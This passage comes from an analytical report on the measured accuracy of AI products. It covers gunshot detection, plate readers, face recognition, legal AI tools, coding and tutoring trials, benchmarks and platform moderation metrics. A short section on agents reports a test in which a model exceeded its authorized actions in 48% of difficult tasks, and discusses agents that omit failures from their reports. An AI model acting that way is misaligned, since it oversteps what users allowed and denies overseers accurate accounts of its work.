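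Estimating precision, the share of alerts triggered by real gunfire, requires knowing how often police find evidence after a real shooting, and that figure is missing. The share of alerts police confirm is roughly precision multiplied by that rate. With 13% of alerts confirmed, precision would be 65% if police find evidence after 20% of real shootings, but 26% if they find it after 50%.

*FY21 - SPI ShotSpotter Expansion Evaluation*, by Mares, Murphy and Maier, examined 68,010 alerts in St. Louis from January 2021 to September 2025. Two of the three work for the city's police. The study grouped alerts and calls about the same event and used a crime report number as a sign that officers had found evidence or a victim. Incidents with only a ShotSpotter alert led to a report number 4.2% of the time, compared with 6.3% for incidents known only from "shots fired" calls. So officers usually find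 nothing even when a person reports gunfire, which supports SoundThinking's argument. But residents also mistake fireworks for guns, so the comparison does not show how many alerts were for real gunfire.

Police also made follow-up searches after 16,729 of the alerts and found evidence in 22% of them. Mares and colleagues add this 22% to the 6% of all ShotSpotter incidents that had a report number from the first response, to get a confirmation rate of 28%. The two percentages have different bases, because the follow-ups covered only about a quarter of alerts. Adding the cases instead gives (3,062 + 3,713) / 50,371 incidents, or about 13%, and less if some incidents appear in both counts. That is close to New York's figure for June 2023, but it is only a minimum for precision.

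The same evaluation also checks recall, which customer complaints measure poorly. In zones with continuous coverage, 94 of 144 outdoor homicides (65%) matched an alert. Mares and colleagues consider this figure conservative because police records often have the time or place of a death slightly wrong. They also found homicides that matched sounds ShotSpotter had dismissed, and they advise police to search those recordings too.

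San Jose, California, tested a rival to ShotSpotter from Flock Safety, the maker of Roseville's plate readers. According to Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*, the city confirmed 50% of the first 123 alerts as gunfire and 34% as false. After Flock recalibrated its sensors in July 2023, 81% were gunfire, 7% were false and 12% were undetermined. This was a small pilot of a different product, so it is weak evidence of ShotSpotter's precision. It does show that a city can classify most of its alerts and that recalibration can make a large difference.

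The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* accurately reports that few ShotSpotter alerts have been proven false, but many responses turn up no usable evidence. The claimed 97% accuracy rate has been neither proven nor refuted. A city could narrow the range of plausible rates by having independent experts listen to a random sample of recordings from unconfirmed alerts, along with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks to measure the experts' error rate.

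The New York figures are now more than three years old. In February 2025 the Comptroller refused to register a renewal of the contract, citing procurement rules. The Comptroller also objected, in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, that ShotSpotter had an incentive to over-report and faced no penalty for false alerts. SoundThinking answered that all its New York contracts include performance standards with financial penalties. The contracts do include these penalties, but under the formula in the audit they apply to missed gunfire.

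Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in September 2024. In November 2026, nearly 72% of its voters urged the mayor to replace it, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026). The city had planned to try one company's system in six police districts, but decided to test several companies' systems after the council objected. Two weeks after the vote, the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026). Testing several systems on the same streets would provide the comparison that this field lacks, but only if the city decides beforehand how to classify alerts for which police find no evidence.

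### Correct reads and outdated lists in Los Angeles

Plate readers are easier to check, because the photograph shows the plate. But a check can still count false alerts that weren't caused by the software misreading a plate. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made 210.6 million reads. The inspector general found 161 alerts in which officers confirmed that the software had read the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen. Another 337 alerts led police to a stolen vehicle.

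In those 161 cases the wanted list was wrong. Entries in California's statewide database stay there until the agency that added them removes them, while Los Angeles's own manual entries expire after three days. In a reply quoted in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, the police said the usual cause was that another police force or the vehicle's owner had been slow to clear a plate. These alerts are as dangerous for a driver as a misread plate, but more accurate cameras would not have prevented any of them.

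Officers can also mark an alert as incorrect when the software misreads a letter, a number or the state. The inspector general's review does not include a count of these alerts, so unlike Roseville's count, it provides no error rate for the AI. It also has no outcomes for Flock's cameras, only for those of another company, Axon, in about 1,500 police cars.

News coverage often missed these distinctions. Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributes a 32.3% error rate to Flock's cameras. That figure is not in the review, but it equals 161 / (161 + 337). The calculation leaves out most of the 5,911 different plates that set off alerts, including 4,575 for which officers recorded no action. 404 Media reported that police had pulled over 161 people, but the inspector general counted alerts and did not state how many led to a stop. The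 inspector general also warned that the records were incomplete, partly because officers in different cars responding to the same incident could enter different outcomes.

The police let their agreement with Flock lapse in July 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the department cited concerns about who owned the data, rather than poor plate reading, and that within a week it was renegotiating with stronger privacy protections. Flock called the lapse a pause, according to Biometric Update's *LAPD's Withdrawal from Flock Exposes Deeper Failures in Camera Oversight*.

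Incomplete police records also weaken claims in Flock's favor. The company has advertised that its readers are "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime" in the United States, based on a study that its own employees conducted and two academics oversaw. One of the academics, Johnny Nhan, said in 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* that he would have done the study much differently. He had since changed his research plans because police departments' data were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics.

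### Crime forecasts in Plainfield

Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that told police which areas, each about 500 feet on a side, were most likely to have a crime during a given shift. Its main evidence was a 2015 study of field trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The researchers, who included the company's founders, found that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did.

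In 2023 the news organization The Markup checked 23,631 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. A forecast counted as correct if someone later reported that a crime of the predicted type had happened at that place and time, so forecasts of crimes that nobody reported counted as misses. Fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, or less than half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. The Markup used forecasts for places that officers had not patrolled, so it is unlikely that patrols had prevented the predicted crimes.

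These results are compatible with the 2015 study because they measure something different. Suppose a town has 670 such areas, three shifts a day and 300 burglaries a year. A randomly chosen area would have a burglary in about 0.04% of shifts. A forecast that was right 0.1% of the time would be more than twice as good as chance, but it would still send officers to the wrong place 999 times in 1,000. The claim that software is better than an analyst is therefore weak when both are nearly always wrong. A Plainfield police captain told The Markup that the department had hardly used the software and had dropped it.

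The product checked in Plainfield has since been discontinued. Geolitica announced that it would close at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking took on its engineers and some of its technology.

### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

Evolv Technology makes walk-through scanners for stadiums, schools and hospitals. It advertised that the scanners' sensors and AI could detect weapons without flagging phones and keys. New York's police tested the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024 and reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns.

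The false positive rate was therefore 118 / 2,737, or 4.3%, and precision was 12 / 130, or 9%. Finding a knife in about one of every eleven searches might be acceptable at a courthouse. On a transport system, the same false positive rate would mean 43,000 needless searches for every million passengers scanned. Recall cannot be calculated from the pilot's counts, as with Roseville's alert log. The counts also do not show how well the scanners detect guns, since there may have been none to find.

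Before the pilot, Evolv's chief executive told investors that subways were not a good use for the product, partly because of interference from the railway. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the scanners perform at a stadium, though it gave New York good reason not to buy them for the subway. Evolv later settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its advertising.

### Face recognition in Britain

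British police use live face recognition to compare people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and retrospective searches to compare a picture from an investigation with millions of stored photographs. The live systems have produced some of the best results in policing. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a government institute, tested the software used by London's Metropolitan Police with volunteers in real streets. At the recommended threshold and with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the software recognized 89% of the volunteers who were on the list and falsely flagged about one passer-by in 6,000.

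The Metropolitan Police's own report for the year to September 2025 lists 10 false alerts among more than three million faces, and 962 arrests. That is around one false alert per 300,000 faces, which is low enough to keep most alerts correct even though wanted people are rare in a crowd. The count depends on officers recognizing a wrong match when they stop someone, and it omits wanted people the cameras missed. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. Ten is a small sample, but if a third of the passers-by were Black, eight or more of the false alerts would be for Black people by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The makeup of the watchlist could explain part of the difference.

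Retrospective search did worse in tests that the Home Office published in December 2025. The laboratory measured how often the software used with the Police National Database proposed a match for someone who was not in the database. At a lower threshold setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. An average over all searches would have hidden these differences.

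Police leaders had raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the disparity. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the leaders reversed the change. Many of the lost matches may have been wrong, so the fall doesn't measure how many useful leads police lost. The Home Office said in response to the published tests that it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent testing and would go through operational trials in 2026.

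## What tests found for generative AI products and agents

Testers of generative AI products have to define an error before they can count any, because a paragraph of text or a finished piece of work isn't simply right or wrong the way a face match is. For example, an answer can reach the right conclusion while citing a court case that decided the opposite. These systems have also improved very fast, so a measured failure applies only to the version tested at the time, and the version now on sale may do much better.

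### Legal research without "hallucinations"

Language models sometimes invent facts, which the industry calls hallucination. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate American legal research, and both sold AI tools as a way to avoid this problem. Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a legal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which uses them to write the answer. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

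For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these tools at Stanford University in spring 2024. They publicly registered their 202 legal questions before the test so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Most were general research questions or questions whose answer depended on the place or date. Thirty asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a mistaken premise.

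The researchers graded every answer by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete. Another grader, using only the written rules, rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

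| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

With 202 questions, the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 23% for a rate of 17%, and 27% to 40% for a rate of 33%. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a database, so retrieval helped.

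Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which left more room for mistakes. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, about 26% of Westlaw's answers would have contained an error, so length explains perhaps half of the gap between the two.

Many of the errors were hard to spot. One Westlaw answer stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about car searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. The case is real and the link worked, so LexisNexis could say that it had kept its promise about "linked" citations. That promise did not cover whether a cited case supports the argument, which a lawyer needs to know.

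### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters complained that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and articles instead of case law. LawNext (2024), a legal technology site, pointed out that the "nearly zero" remark had been about AI-Assisted Research. The complaint was correct, but the company had refused three requests for access to that product. It granted access after the study came out, and the retest produced the 33% figure.

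Mike Dahn, who runs Westlaw's product management, then wrote on a Thomson Reuters blog that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely ask. Accuracy did vary by question type, but Magesh and colleagues found that it was highest on questions with a mistaken premise, probably the least typical group, and lower on everyday research. A looser definition of accuracy might explain more of the difference, but Dahn's post does not define the term.

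Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, also objected to the word "hallucination", which people often take to mean pure fabrication, and complained that critics ignore how much harm an error does. The point about harm is fair for lawyers who check every source, as the company instructs on the product's home page, but it is a weaker defense of the company, which had advertised that the product avoids hallucinations.

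LexisNexis told Law360 that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). LexisNexis also promoted the first version of the study on its website, because Lexis+ AI had outperformed its rival. Magesh and colleagues found no clear published evidence behind either company's claims.

### Newer legal tools

The 2024 figures are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that, after the Stanford test, LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel in August 2025.

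*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer features that both companies advertise as able to survey the law in all 50 states within minutes. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. The correct answers came from tables that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend six months compiling. The researchers also tested STARA, a tool that some of them had helped build.

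| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the ground truth | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. The attorneys also made mistakes, which is why the table includes the last row. Afane and colleagues checked all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives against the statutes. In 135 cases, STARA was right and the attorneys had overlooked a law.

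The researchers did not check the commercial tools as fully as STARA. On three sample questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives turned out to be correct, as did 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8. A full check might still not raise their scores, because any law that both the attorneys and the tool had missed would count as a new error. STARA had other advantages. It spent days on the task, and Westlaw accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they supplied with each question.

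Other products have done better on ordinary questions. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the evaluation company Vals AI, tested ChatGPT and three specialist legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on about 200 questions written by law firms. Practicing lawyers answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist products but cited weaker sources.

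However, Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published range therefore omits at least one product, and vendors have more reason to withdraw after a bad score than a good one. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is a customer.

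Lawyers continue to submit court filings that contain AI errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The growth does not show that the tools are getting worse, because more lawyers now use AI and more judges look for its mistakes. The same paper reports that invented citations did not fall steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. OpenAI has since moved to its GPT-6 models.

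Most of the earlier known cases involved consumer chatbots, but there have been problems with professional tools too. In April 2026 a federal appeals court criticized briefs that a lawyer's staff had drafted with CoCounsel. The judges became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results", and then found three faulty citations, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* reports that the lawyer had not checked the draft properly.

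One brief is not enough to estimate CoCounsel's error rate. Thomson Reuters has begun testing the product on the company's own benchmark, and Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, describes experienced attorneys reviewing CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Outside testing has been slower, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found only a handful of independent studies of legal AI, each covering particular tools on a different task at one point in time.

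### Programmers who felt faster

Buyers of AI tools often rely on what users tell them, and a trial by the research organization METR showed how wrong users can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which would take an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Programmers who used AI mainly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

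Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The result covers only tools from the first half of 2025 and 16 people who knew their large, mature projects unusually well, and such people have the least to gain from an assistant. The gap between perceived and measured speed may matter for longer, because surveys and testimonials capture only perceived speed. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Because the trial's participants misjudged their own speed, that estimate should not be treated as a measurement.

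METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. AI saved 18% of the time for the 10 who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% for the other 47, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers declined to join a study that required them to do some work without AI. Others left particular tasks out of the study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

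Leaving out tasks in this way understates the benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If programmers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving will be 17%.

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed programmers up materially, by more than the raw data suggest. There is other evidence that the work has changed. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of the days that contributors worked, they produced something that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models made those time estimates, and the finding may not carry over to other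 firms because the contributors were working on an AI company's own product. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are long out of date, so it does not describe today's coding agents.

### AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee

Companies have promoted generative AI as a personal tutor for every student. Two randomized trials reported in 2026 gave very different results. The last column shows where the effect would put a student who would otherwise rank in the middle of the class.

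| Trial | Measure | Effect in standard deviations | Middle student moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Math test | +0.26 | 60th percentile |
| Tennessee, per school year | Math test | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd or 53rd percentile |

In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that coaches students through problems. According to *Teaching with Gemini*, the trial involved 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, and teachers were asked to use the tool in half of their weekly lessons. The measured gain covers all students assigned to the tool, including those who used it little. Google DeepMind (2026) describes this gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion implies that students in comparable countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a year. Where students usually learn faster, the same gain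 would equal fewer years of progress.

Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports the Tennessee trial, in 18 middle schools. Students practiced on Khan Academy, an online learning site, during their daily remedial math sessions, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available. The gains were about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. One likely reason is that students seldom used the tutor and, when they did, rarely discussed real mathematics with it.

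In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a different figure from the same paper: 0.14 standard deviations, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. A school might reasonably hope for that effect if it can keep its students active all year, but it should expect something closer to 0.07 if it only buys access.

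Students used some AI tutors far more than others. Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* reports that the average student in Sierra Leone spent 15 hours with the tool, or nearly two hours a week. Another AI tutoring program expected students to spend an hour a week, but they averaged about two minutes in one American district and five in another, according to LA School Report. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way".

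The teacher's part may matter as much as the software. Teachers in Sierra Leone planned lessons around the tool and moved between pairs of students as they worked, so the trial measured the combined effect of the tool and the new way of teaching. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) examined classroom support separately in 83 Indian boarding schools that all had Khan Academy, and found that better support for using it in class raised results considerably. A vendor that advertises the Sierra Leone figure to a school without such support is therefore citing evidence about a different service.

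### Benchmark scores and reruns

AI companies usually advertise their models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. An outsider who runs the same benchmark can get a lower score for several reasons, even after confirming that the provider is serving the advertised model.

One reason is data leakage. Benchmark questions often circulate on the web, and models learn from text collected there. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for this in a popular test of fixing software bugs. Without seeing the code, models could name the faulty file from the bug description up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. Some of the benchmark scores therefore probably reflected memorization. Fresh questions avoid this problem, which is why Vals AI did not show its questions to vendors.

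A company can also test many variants of a model and publish the best result. Suppose ten variants each take a 200-question test, and each would get 70% right in the long run. If luck affects each variant separately, the best score will be about 75% on average. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high position on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that position, and the version Meta released ranked much lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch.

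Extra computation raises scores too. A model that solves a problem in 40% of attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts 92% of the time, if the attempts are independent and the tester can recognize a correct solution. Customers who pay for only one attempt get the 40% success rate. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. When Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it solved about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. The released o3 was also a different model from the one announced in December. Epoch AI's test therefore gave buyers a better idea of what they would get, but it did not prove the original figure false.

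The supporting software, called scaffolding, controls what information the model receives, which tools it can use and whether it can check its work and try again. Changing how a product divides up a job can have a similar effect. When Afane and colleagues put 24 of their legal questions to Lexis+ AI, it got 66% right when asked about all 50 states at once and 83% when asked about three states at a time. The difference was only four questions, but half of the 24 answers changed.

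Some launch claims have outside support. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a 2026 model, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Kamradt reported that the model beat the foundation's baseline for human efficiency on 96% of the levels and effectively reached human performance on the test. A statement from the benchmark's owner is much better evidence than a company's own score, although the benchmark tests puzzle-solving rather than the work customers need done.

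### Agents that report on their own work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as finding files, changing code and running tests, and then reports what it did. Many users read only the report, so each report serves as a claim about the agent's performance.

An agent's report that it completed a task can be true and still omit something the user needs to know, such as how it did so. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond what they are authorized to do. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, did so in 48% of cases. The test examined the model's actions, not its reports, but a customer told only that the task was complete would not learn of such a breach.

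Reports that leave out failures would also inflate any success rate that a customer calculates from them. Suppose an agent fails at 100 of 1,000 tasks but reports only 60 of the failures. The customer will record a success rate of 94% instead of 90% and count 40 unfinished jobs as complete. An agent that fails at only 50 tasks but reports just 10 of the failures would leave the same number hidden. To find hidden failures, the customer has to open the files or rerun the tests on a random sample of the jobs reported as done.

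## What platforms' own figures say about automated content moderation

Social networks also report on their own systems, and they report too many decisions for any outsider to check one by one. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms reported to the European Union for the second half of 2025. Platforms publish several figures for how well their software makes such decisions, but the best-known one leaves out everything the software misses.

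### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes a typical sequence of checks. First, rate limits stop accounts that post or act so fast that they are probably bots. Matching software then compares a post's text, links, images, audio and video with a list of items Meta has already judged to break its rules, and usually removes exact or near-identical copies. Matching can't recognize new violations, and if an item is listed by mistake, the software can remove every copy of it.

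A classifier learns from posts that human reviewers have labeled, then estimates how likely a new post is to break a particular rule. The platform sets thresholds for acting on that estimate. It might, for example, automatically remove posts that score 0.95 or above, send those between 0.60 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest alone. Facebook can also demote a post so that fewer people see it.

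Platforms have more recently added large language models, which can be given the written rule along with the post and so rely less on thousands of labeled examples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits these models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of content views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

Human reviewers work through user reports and posts the software has flagged, starting with those that are most severe, spreading fastest or most likely to break a rule. Their decisions become training data for the classifiers. Users can appeal if Meta removes their post or rejects their report.

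Before launching a new tool, Meta runs a silent trial on current posts. The tool logs the action it would have taken but does not take it, and reviewers score the results.

The share of removals that software decides alone depends on the rule. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The share was 99% for spam and 94% for nudity, but 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Context matters more for the last three, since the same words can be a threat or a joke between friends.

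### The proactive rate

For years, platforms most often cited the proactive rate as evidence that their AI worked. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that the company found before anyone reported it. Recall is instead measured against all the violating content on the platform, including content that nobody removed.

The proactive rate can be much higher than recall. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts, and a platform removes 50, of which it found 49 before a user reported them. Its proactive rate is 98% and its recall is 5%. If the platform had ignored the one user report, its proactive rate would have risen to 100% and its recall would have fallen to 4.9%.

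In 2021 Facebook reported a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech. That autumn The Wall Street Journal published much lower estimates from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had disclosed. According to one estimate, from March 2021, automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech.

| Figure for hate speech, 2021 | What Facebook counted | As a share of | Value |
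|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Hate speech removed before a user reported it | All hate speech removed | Over 97% |
| Internal estimate | Views of hate speech that automated systems removed | All views of hate speech | 3–5% |
| Prevalence | Views of hate speech | All views of content | About 0.05% |

All three figures can be true at once. Facebook replied that the internal estimate covered only removals by AI, not other measures such as demoting posts. It asked to be judged by prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, which was about five in every 10,000. Prevalence is a better measure than the proactive rate because it includes what the platform missed. But it does not isolate the software's contribution, since prevalence is also low on a platform where few people post hate speech.

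Meta still publishes proactive rates. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, cites leaked documents in which Meta estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta called the leaked evidence selective. The 92% rate can't show whether the estimate was too high, because it leaves out the scam ads that stayed up.

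### What the Digital Services Act asks for

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also give these indicators for each official EU language.

The Digital Services Act does not define "accuracy". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warned that this vagueness allowed deficient reporting. Literal accuracy is unsuitable when violating posts are rare, and the law does not specify a dataset or a ground truth. They argued that the law's purpose supports reading "accuracy" as precision and recall. Low precision means that a platform is restricting lawful speech, and low recall means that it is failing to protect users.

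Before the rules changed, Meta chose its own indicator, the share of automatically actioned items that it later restored. For the first half of 2025, Meta reported 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Its separate table for ordinary content on Facebook showed rates from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so every language was above the combined figure. The two tables cover different things, and the first alone gives too favorable an impression of how the software handles people's posts. Meta describes the measure as only roughly indicative, because some restored items were not errors and many errors are never restored.

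Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on content moderation data at the design company Canva, argues that the DSA "asks for the wrong metrics". He distinguishes operational metrics, which count removals or appeals, from evaluation metrics, which depend on a person judging whether decisions were right. Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, for example, but nobody could tell from the counts whether users had posted more of it, the software had improved, or Meta had started removing innocent pictures. Davy accepts that the accuracy indicators are an exception, but considers those that platforms have published essentially meaningless. He adds that the Commission's later reporting rules cover only the format.

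The EU now requires more than that. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced compulsory templates, starting with data from July 2025. The templates have separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall, and platforms must report results for each type of moderation system. Platforms must also describe how they calculated the figures and give a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. The templates therefore cover precision, recall and prevalence, Davy's three examples of evaluation metrics.

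But Davy is right that the rules don't define the metrics. They include no formulas or required sample, and they don't specify who decides whether a post was violating. The instructions even call for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this would make recall always 100%, because removed posts include none that the software missed, and accuracy would equal precision. To calculate a meaningful recall, a platform has to include posts that the software left up, and the regulation lets the platform choose which ones. The figures also cover only automated tools, and information on the accuracy of human reviewers is optional.

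### The figures for late 2025

The first reports on the new templates came out in early 2026. Trujillo and colleagues collected the eight platforms' overall figures. The last column below shows the share of violating content that the test set must have contained if all three figures come from the same set of cases. That column does not come from the platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
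|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
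| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

For Facebook's row, as for the plate readers, accuracy is not very informative because violating posts are rare. If 1,000 of every 1,000,000 posts break the rules, software with a recall of 0.52 removes 520 of them. At a precision of 0.96, those 520 are 96% of everything it removes, so it also removes about 22 posts that don't break the rules.

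| | Breaks the rules | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 520 | 22 |
| Left up | 480 | 998,978 |

The software correctly classifies 520 violating posts and 998,978 non-violating posts out of 1,000,000. Its accuracy is therefore 99.95%, which rounds to the reported 1.00, even though it misses nearly half of the violating posts.

Spam may also raise Facebook's overall precision considerably, since it made up 56% of the platform's automatic removals of ordinary content in the first half of 2025. If 99% of spam removals were correct, an overall precision of 96% would mean that only 92% of the other removals were correct.

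The table's recall figures for Facebook, 5% in 2021 and 52% in 2025, are not comparable. The 2021 estimate was for views of hate speech, which is hard to detect, while the 2025 figure covers all kinds of violation in the EU.

### Working back to the test set

The last column of the table comes from simple algebra. Write *a* for accuracy, *q* for precision and *r* for recall. For each violating post in the test set, the software makes 1 − *r* misses and *r*(1 − *q*)/*q* wrongful removals on average. Since errors make up 1 − *a* of all cases, the share of violating posts is

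*p* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *q*)/*q*).

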